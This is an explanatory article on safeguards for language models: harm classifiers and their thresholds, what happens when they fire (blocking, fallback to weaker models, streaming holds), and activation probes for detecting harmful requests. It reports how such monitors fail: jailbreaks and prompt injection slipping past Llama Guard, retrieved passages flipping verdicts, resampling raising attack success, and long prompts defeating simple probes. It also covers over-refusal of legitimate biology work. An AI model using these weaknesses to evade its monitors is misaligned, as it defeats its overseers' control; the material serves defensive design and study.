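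A classifier trained on generated data may learn to recognise the generator's style rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 5,681 attacks built from techniques and rewriting methods kept out of the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers can handle unfamiliar attacks, although the same team designed the training data and the test.

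### Requests unlike the training data

A classifier can miss far more of one kind of harm than another, even when its false positive rate is almost the same. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's text classifier, on two sets of actions by AI agents. On the first, 60 actions that Ray put together, it missed 15% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. There Llama Guard missed 46% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' tasks.

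Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard's categories describe harmful content and carry over only partly to the rules that agents have to follow. Both sets are small (AgentDojo supplied only 35 attackers' goals) and both concern tool use, so this is not a clean comparison between content and tool use. Some of the difference may also come from missing information. An instruction to send an email can be acceptable from the user but an attack from a web page, and Llama Guard received the instruction without its source, so a better classifier would have the same difficulty with the same text.

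Even harmless additions to a prompt can change a classifier's verdict. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and the two gpt-oss models, prompted to act as classifiers, on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each.

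On average, the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the requests. The figure was about 3% for the most stable model and 24% for Llama Guard 4. Every request was harmful, so a change from "unsafe" to "safe" was always a mistake, and on average 72% of the changes went in that direction. When the same models judged answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. In a manual check of 150 of these changes, 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

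Adding one passage caused most of the verdict changes that adding ten did. Passages chosen at random rather than for relevance also changed verdicts, though usually somewhat fewer. Telling the classifiers to take account of the added context helped only slightly, as did letting the gpt-oss models reason for longer.

An operator can avoid part of this problem by classifying the user's question before the software adds any documents. The documents then need a separate check because they may contain injected instructions. Llama Guard missed nearly half of the injection goals in Ray's test. It also makes sense to measure a classifier's error rates on prompts in exactly the form the product will send. She et al. found that stability also depends on whether the classifier is checking requests or answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable member of its family on requests and the most stable on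 answers.

### Choosing the threshold

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their input and output classifiers together. They tried many pairs of thresholds and rejected any that caused too many false positives on ordinary and borderline prompts. For example, a pair could add at most 0.5% to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat. From the remaining pairs they chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks.

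Their paper describes two systems with very different trade-offs. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the early one, and none of their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But that system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. The later system increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. They also ran a related version on prompts from the earlier exercise, but that version followed different rules and had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The paper therefore does not show that one system achieved both the early system's resistance to red-teamers and the later system's small increase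 in refusals. Anthropic has since written that a bug-bounty programme for the first generation uncovered one universal jailbreak.

In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the separate input and output classifiers. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which is the increase in refusals on a sample of conversations for a classifier covering chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of production traffic that a classifier with broader rules refused in its first week. By that measure, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the text-only cascade 0.036%. Anthropic's public summary reports an 87% drop by comparing the 0.38% with the 0.05% flag rate of the later system that starts with a probe. Measured from 0.073% instead, the drop would be about 32%.

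Harmful requests are so rare that a classifier's flag rate barely depends on how many of them it catches. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and its classifier flags 500 exchanges, or 0.05% of the total. These numbers are invented, though the flag rate is realistic.

| Invented example | Catches all ten | Catches none |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged | 500 | 500 |
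| Harmful exchanges flagged | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 490 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 98% | 100% |

Both classifiers flag the same share of traffic, so an operator who knows only the flag rate cannot tell a perfect detector of harm from a useless one. Checking a sample of traffic by hand would not help much, because 5,000 exchanges would contain only 0.05 harmful ones on average. The operator has to measure the two error rates on different data, using ordinary traffic for false positives and deliberate attacks for misses. The measured false positive rate is fairly reliable, but the measured miss rate depends on how closely the test attacks resemble those that real attackers will try.

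An operator can also start from a target miss rate. Ray does this with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of known harmful examples. With n examples and a target miss rate δ, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest, rounds (n + 1)δ down to a whole number k, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. For 39 examples and a 5% target, k is 40 × 0.05 = 2, so the classifier flags anything that scores at least as high as the second-lowest example. With fewer than 19 examples, k is 0, and the operator can guarantee a 5% miss rate only by blocking everything.

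This happened to all 23 classifiers that Ray tested, because each calibration set contained only about half of the 35 attacker goals in AgentDojo. At a target of 10%, a classifier based on Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the goals but blocked 78% of users' legitimate tasks. The guarantee also holds only if future harmful requests resemble the examples, and attackers have a strong incentive to write requests that don't.

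### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose to accept many false positives in order to miss less harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company considers probably harmless but blocks anyway. This amounts to setting a low score threshold. Suppose that most harmful requests score above 0.8 but one occasionally scores only 0.5 (these numbers are invented too). A threshold of 0.8 would miss that request, while a threshold of 0.4 would catch it but also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

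Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, which helps both defenders and attackers. It would prefer to allow most low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and all benign use, such as debugging. The safety margin covers a large part of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's safeguards on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared with the refusal rates above.

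A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that lowers scores only a little may get a borderline request through but not a seriously harmful one. Anthropic considers a method that Amazon researchers found in June 2026 to be an attack of this kind. The method led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

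A better classifier can reduce both missed harm and false positives, which moving the threshold cannot. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then went to the weaker model. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so it is unclear how much of this drop came from missing more harmful requests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin than Fable 5 at launch, yet fewer false positives.

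## Deciding what happens when a text classifier fires

A threshold determines how often a classifier fires, but the operator still has to decide what the software does next. Since harmful requests are rare, most flagged users may have asked for something harmless, so the action has to be tolerable for them too. A system that handles only text has seven options, which the operator can combine.

| Action | What the user sees | What it costs | How it goes wrong |
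|---|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | A notice and no answer | Little, if the check finishes before the protected model starts | Harmless users get nothing, even if the answer would have been safe |
| Stop the answer midway | The start of an answer, then a notice | The tokens generated so far, and a classifier that runs throughout | The harmful part may already be on the screen |
| Replace the answer | A standard refusal or a safer rewrite, after a wait | The discarded answer, plus a second one for a rewrite | A rewrite can keep some of the harm |
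| Sample another answer | An ordinary answer, later than usual | A full answer for each attempt | Each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss harm |
| Add an instruction and run the model again | A more cautious answer | A second run if the first had begun | A jailbroken model may ignore the instruction |
| Send the request to another model | An answer, usually from a weaker model | A second model has to process the whole conversation | Harmless users get worse answers, and the weaker model may still help with harm |
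| Log the exchange for review | Nothing at first | Storage, reviewers' time and some of the users' privacy | Reviewers act after the answer has gone out |

Sampling again makes sense only when the classifier flagged the answer, because a new answer doesn't change a flagged prompt. Resampling also makes the classifier easier to beat. Suppose a jailbreak makes every answer harmful and the classifier misses 5% of them at random. If the software draws up to ten answers and shows the first that passes, the attacker's chance of success rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the real increase would probably be smaller, but an operator still has reason to allow very few attempts.

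Logging can reveal harm that no single exchange shows. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and checks the summaries for account-level problems, such as influence operations made up of innocent-looking requests. With the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. It uses the records to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives.

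Providers can act against an account based on what the logs show. OpenAI emails a warning to organisations whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. Mistakenly blocking a user can be much worse than mistakenly refusing a request, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

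### A stopped answer in Anthropic's API

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes what a developer's program receives when a classifier stops a Claude model during an answer. The response has HTTP status 200, which indicates success, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss the refusal. The "stop_reason" field is set to "refusal", and another field gives a category, such as "cyber", with a one-sentence explanation.

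Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Some false alarms depend more on the format of a request than on its subject. For example, a prompt that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer can trigger the extraction category, and the developer then has to change the prompt. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, which covers an older model, warned that encoded text and even long identifiers for code versions could set off a weapons filter.

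A refusal can come before any output or partway through it. If it comes partway through, Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial output, but a program that displays text as it arrives has already shown it to the user. The customer also pays for the prompt and the text generated before the refusal.

Anthropic doesn't charge for refusals that arrive before any output in some categories, but it does in biology, competing models and reasoning extraction, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the categories where it measured few false positives, which makes sense because the charge also penalises every customer whose harmless request the classifier flags.

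After a refusal, the developer has to remove or reword the turn that caused it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, because the refused content is still in the conversation history (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A chat program normally sends the whole history with each new message, so if a student's third chemistry question triggers the classifier, the program sends it again with the fourth. Deleting the third question solves this, while clearing the conversation also loses the first two questions and their answers.

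The user may not have typed the text that triggered the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Rewording the last message won't help if the triggering text is in an attached file.

### A refusal the model writes itself

Bricken and colleagues wrote in their June 2026 guide that the model's own refusals carried the same "refusal" code as a classifier's, but Anthropic's current API documentation lists them as ordinary text responses. A developer who wants to count every refusal therefore has to check the text of responses as well as the codes.

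A refusal from the model is easier for the user to work with because it becomes part of the conversation. The user can ask for the reason or explain the purpose of the request, and the developer doesn't have to reset anything.

The model can also decline part of a request and answer the rest, whereas a harm classifier returns a score and cannot write an answer. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this works badly for dual-use subjects, because a general answer can be safe where a detailed one would help someone cause harm. They instead train the model on whether its output is safe. OpenAI gives the example of a question about fireworks, where a flat refusal doesn't help someone who is really trying to fix a display. Anthropic has worked with ThroughLine, which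 provides online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm, so that it doesn't simply refuse to talk to them.

A classifier helps because a prompt that gets past the model's training must also get past a separate system. When Sharma and colleagues replayed red-teaming prompts, the classifiers caught most of the harm that safety training had let through. Most operators will want both the model's own refusals and the classifier's.

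### Sending the request to a weaker model

Fallback means sending a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advised developers to retry blocked requests on the older Sonnet 4. For Fable 5, it made the switch automatic in its own apps, but API developers have to turn it on.

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. Falling back to Opus also made a very broad classifier tolerable, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 earlier. It estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

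The broad biology classifier changed Anthropic's policy. Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with risky research that doesn't mention weapons, and that the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. This skill is useful both for gene therapy and for designing dangerous viruses.

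Users complained about the false positives. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes a former Anthropic scientist, Behnam Neyshabur: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Some of the anger was about Anthropic's plan, since dropped, for downgrades that users could not see.

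In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the original biology classifier with a retrained one that has more permissive rules. Experts inside and outside the company advised on those rules. Users can now expect Fable 5 itself to explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with more permissive safeguards.

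By the time of the August change, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as capable but without Fable 5's level of biological ability, so it can give a malicious user less help. Anthropic now also sends flagged requests about developing advanced language models to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

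Fallback keeps the stronger model's abilities from the user, but it doesn't stop the weaker model from helping. For example, when the classifier blocks the jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported in June, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, which it found could identify the same software vulnerabilities. This is reasonable if the aim is to withhold abilities that only Fable 5 has. An operator who wants to block a certain kind of help entirely also needs safeguards on the weaker model, such as the classifiers that Opus models have.

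If Fable 5's classifier fires before any output, Opus answers instead, and the user waits for both attempts. If it fires while an answer is streaming, Anthropic says Opus continues from the text already on the screen. If the answer isn't being streamed, the software discards the partial text and Opus starts over.

For about an hour afterwards, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. This avoids paying for attempts that Fable 5's classifiers would probably block again, but one false positive can leave a user with the weaker model for the rest of a conversation. In Anthropic's apps, the user can switch back, though the original request may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation.

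Switching models costs extra because the new model cannot use the old one's KV cache and has to process the conversation again. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing a cache normally costs 1.25 or 2 times the basic input price, and reading one costs a tenth of it. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, a switch would therefore cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens at the lower write rate, compared with 10,000 for reading an existing cache. Anthropic refunds the difference for most of its models.

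If the weaker model is overloaded, the fallback fails and the user gets the refusal after all. When a program runs several AI agents, each agent's requests need their own fallback setting. Anyone who measures a model's performance also has to know which model answered, or they could attribute Opus's answers to Fable. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that the software records which model gave each answer.

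### Holding text back or letting it through

People expect a chatbot's answer to appear as the model writes it, so even when a classifier runs during generation, the operator must either hold text back for each check or let some harmful text reach users before the classifier flags it.

Amazon and Microsoft let customers choose whether text is scanned before or after it is sent to the user. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. By default, Bedrock holds back each chunk of an answer until the guardrail has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk immediately, scans it in the background and blocks the rest of the answer if it finds a problem. It cannot mask sensitive information in this mode.

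Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same choice for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. In asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 English words. In its example, a user asks for song lyrics, and the filter's verdict covers characters 65 to 1,056. The service has already sent those characters to the application when the verdict arrives. This delay may not matter much for song lyrics, but 170 words are enough for the essential steps of some dangerous procedures.

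Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal developer tools. An application in asynchronous mode should be able to remove text it has already displayed, but by then someone may already have read the text or a program may have saved a copy.

Chunk size also determines how many checks an answer needs. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, so a 3,000-character answer needs 60. An interval of 1,000 characters would need only three, but the answer would appear in large blocks. Even a classifier that checks every chunk before release can let a harmful passage through if its purpose only becomes clear later in the answer. The only way to avoid this is to hold back the entire answer until it has been checked.

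When a user appears to be violating its policies, OpenAI may hold back the entire answer until it passes an additional check. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that the user sees a notice about the delay and can choose to retry with a faster but less capable model. Anthropic's apps instead switch models by default. Most OpenAI users never have to wait, but an account with many recent requests that looked risky, such as a security researcher's, can face the extra check on every request for a time, even a request for a recipe.

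### What these actions cannot do

Operators who have access only to text cannot directly change the reasoning behind an answer. If a jailbreak has led the model to treat a harmful request as legitimate, stopping the answer doesn't correct that judgment, and resampling starts from the same prompt. Falling back to another model discards the original reasoning. When Opus continues an answer that Fable 5 began, Anthropic gives it only the visible text, so Opus has to do its own reasoning from there.

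Removing one harmful element while the model keeps writing is also difficult. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, an add-on for the website software Drupal, replaces anything between two chosen markers with a safe message and lets the rest through, but it works only if something has put the markers in the right places. The hidden passage also stays in the model's context unless the software stops the model and edits what it has written. If a filter hides the name of a tool in the second step of a lock-picking guide, the model may well use the name again in the fifth.

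A text-only guardrail also cannot smoothly adjust how cautious the model is, for example by making an answer less detailed in proportion to the classifier's score. The operator can instead assign different actions to different scores. For example, it could log exchanges above 0.3, add an instruction above 0.5, use a fallback above 0.7 and block above 0.9. These four levels of response may be enough for many products.

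Added instructions and second attempts recover part of what is missing. An instruction to explain the general principle but omit the procedure can produce the kind of partial answer that Yuan and colleagues recommend. The instruction becomes part of the prompt, so it affects the model's reasoning as well as its wording. A rewrite can remove one passage and repair the text around it.

In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, safe rewrites stopped as many jailbreaks as blocking did, which is some evidence that rewriting works. But the experiment used finished answers, so it does not show how well a rewrite works once the user has read half of the original.

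A second attempt takes time and another run of the model. The operator cannot set the strength of an instruction as a number, and other text in the prompt may override the instruction. The classifier therefore has to check the new answer, and the software needs a final action, usually a block, in case that answer also fails.

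## Reading activations with a probe

An operator who runs the protected model can check its activations with a probe, in addition to checking its text. A probe can use thousands of times less compute than a second language model, but it needs careful training, and a simple probe can fail almost completely on prompts much longer than those it was trained on.

### From activations to a probability

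A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector at one token, w holds the weights and b is the constant. Researchers call z a logit, the same name they use for a model's next-token scores. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher logits give higher probabilities. Suppose the activations are (1, −2, 0.5), the weights are (2, −1, 4) and the constant is −5. Then

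z = 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) + 4 × 0.5 − 5 = 1

and the probability of harm is about 73%. A real probe does the same thing with thousands of numbers.

Training changes only w and b, not the protected model. A linear probe measures only how far the activations lie along one direction, so it can work only if the protected model already represents something close to harm along such a direction. Unlike a text classifier, which must interpret the request itself, a probe relies on the protected model's interpretation.

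Cunningham and colleagues built their main test probe on the activations from all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers, joined into one long vector. Probes that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. They trained the main probe on labels from a text classifier, also made from Sonnet 4, that scored each exchange from 0 to 1. Yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the exchanges in the training set did not improve the probe.

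### Averaging scores over 16 tokens

The formula gives a new probability at every token, and a system that checks answers as they stream stops the answer at the first probability above the threshold. A single odd token can therefore block a harmless answer. In a long explanation of how vaccines work, for example, the name of one pathogen might briefly push the probability above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by training the probe on the average logit of the latest 16 tokens:

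z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12. The high token alone gives a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average logit is (15 × (−4) + 12) / 16 = −3, which gives about 5%. A harmful passage should produce high logits for many tokens in a row, so the average still rises. In their tests, windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones gave worse results.

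In operation, the software uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average in fixed proportions. It stores only one number per conversation, whereas a window of 16 would need to store the last 16 logits.

### Weighting the loss towards confident predictions of harm

The other change deals with labels that describe whole exchanges. Two conversations might open with the same ordinary question about fermentation, but one stays harmless while the other turns to growing a dangerous pathogen. The opening is then labeled "harmless" in the first conversation and "harmful" in the second, although the text is identical. With ordinary cross-entropy, the probe does best by predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening, which is wrong in both conversations.

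Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position a weight that grows with its logit:

L = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, p̄ₜ), where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, p̄ₜ is the probability computed from z̄ₜ, and the sum over s covers every position. The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits.

Suppose a harmful exchange has two positions, a harmless opening with a logit of −4 and a harmful part with a logit of 2. Their losses are 4.02 and 0.13. In a plain average, the opening would account for 97% of the loss, so training would mostly teach the probe to classify harmless text as harmful. The new formula gives the opening a weight of only 0.25%, so it contributes about 0.01 to the loss. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no effect on the loss, and raise its score when the harm appears.

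The same weights also penalize false alarms heavily. In a harmless exchange with logits of −4 at 999 positions and 2 at one, the mistaken position gets 29% of the weight, compared with 0.1% in a plain average. This suits a streaming guardrail, where one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the answer. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would work less well, because it would also penalize strongly negative logits on the harmless opening, where they are correct.

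Attacks succeeded most often when Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with neither change. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. The combination also did better than the gradual shift to a running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used for their text classifier.

### What a probe costs

For each activation it reads, a linear probe does one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and count 46 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers:

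2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate classifier has to run a whole language model. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, around 21,000 times as many as the probe. A deeper or wider protected model would increase the probe's operations in proportion, but even if they doubled, the classifier would still need more than 10,000 times as many. The protected model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to that.

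These figures leave out the work of moving activations, which matters more in training. At two bytes per number, the activations of all 46 layers take about 377 kilobytes per token, or 7.5 gigabytes for a 20,000-token exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to run the protected model again during training than to save its activations and load them. They could also train several versions of the probe on the same fresh activations. Google's researchers recommend saving activations to disk, but their probes read just one layer, so they have far less to store. An operator who wants to try many designs has good reason to start with one layer, even though Anthropic's results favour using all the layers.

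### How it compared with text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers who had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed exchanges to the training data. They compared the probe with the two text classifiers from their earlier cascade, one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of its size. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

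The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one. When it used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe is only a weighted sum, so this result suggests that Sonnet 4 had already computed most of what a detector needs to recognise these attacks.

But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The WildChat threshold could not prevent this, because most chatbot conversations have little to do with laboratory science. A service for biologists would need to set the threshold on its own traffic. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so nobody could change a prompt after the probe caught it. And it counted an attack as stopped if the detector fired at any point in the answer, which may understate the attacks' success rates, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

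### Why long prompts defeated a simple probe

Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Gemini models accept prompts of about a million, and János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that this difference in length can ruin a probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

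Their simplest probe computes a linear score for each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. It missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the 200 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above zero. With 800 other tokens, the average is 1.2, so the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the same request.

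An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens matter. It gives each token a relevance score sⱼ as well as a harm score vⱼ, and takes a weighted average:

f = Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

But the harmful tokens have to share the total weight with every other token. If each of the 200 harmful tokens has a relevance of 5 and every other token has a relevance of 0, they get 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 3% in the long prompt, because it has so many irrelevant tokens. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

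The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes the weighted average within a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the prompt, and keeps the highest result:

f = maxₜ (Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)), with j running from t − 9 to t

A window that falls inside the harmful request now gets the same score however much code surrounds the request. The probe also passes each activation vector through a small neural network first, so it is no longer linear. It uses ten sets of relevance and harm scores instead of one. It missed 3% of long attacks.

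| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that keeps the highest single-token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |
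| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading text | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Keeping only the highest single-token scores catches even more attacks, but a long prompt gives many more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger one 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would trigger one 59% of the time. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens filters out many of these accidental high scores.

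Adding long prompts to the training data also fixed the attention probe, but it made training cost 22 times as much, mostly because of memory. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the activations of a single layer take about 8 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. The full set did not fit in memory even on a large cluster of AI chips, so the software had to keep moving data in and out during training. Changing how the probe combines its scores gave similar overall accuracy without that expense.

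Linear probes can perform better than the 99% figure suggests. On public datasets of short texts, Google's linear probe reached a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary linear classifier from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings would still leave the problem of averaging over a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to classify the same text, also struggled with long prompts, missing more than half of the long attacks.

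Google and Anthropic both settled on probes that average over a short stretch of text and act on the highest result. Anthropic's does this because it stops the answer the first time the smoothed score crosses the threshold. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, provides some independent support for this approach. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and found that keeping the highest scores works better than averaging them.

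It is less clear which design is best. The differences between Google's top few probes were not statistically significant, and the results depended partly on each probe's random starting values. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained every design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They tested only prompts and only one layer, so their results do not show how an all-layer probe would handle a million tokens or how their own probe would handle a streaming answer. The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up gradually over several turns, and jailbreaks remained a problem for every detector they tried.

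### Rules over smaller signals

A probe trained on harm in general gives a single score with no indication of what produced it. *GAVEL* (2026) proposes detecting more specific elements in the activations, such as making a threat or discussing a payment, and writing rules that combine them. A rule against extortion could require both, so that a question about a bank transfer would not trigger it. An operator can change a rule without retraining the detectors, and a reviewer can see which elements triggered it. However, someone has to anticipate the combinations that matter, and an attack that fits none of the rules goes undetected.

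### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of the model describes an activation vector in words and a second copy rebuilds the vector from the description, give a much fuller account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimise the squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt vector ĥ:

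L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The second copy can learn from the gradient of this error. The first copy outputs text, and sampling tokens breaks the gradient, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error.

At first, the copy that writes descriptions produces nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start by training both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation. They measure what fraction of the variation among activations the rebuilt vectors capture, where always guessing the average vector would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

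The reward depends on how well the second copy rebuilds the vector, so it doesn't directly require the description to be true. The descriptions contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

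Used like this, the descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In a separate test, the researchers edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured information the model was using.

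The length of the descriptions is a serious obstacle for a guardrail, because describing every token of an answer would take far more computation than writing the answer. A second system would also have to read the descriptions and decide whether they indicate harm. The method is better suited to examining a few important moments in a conversation.

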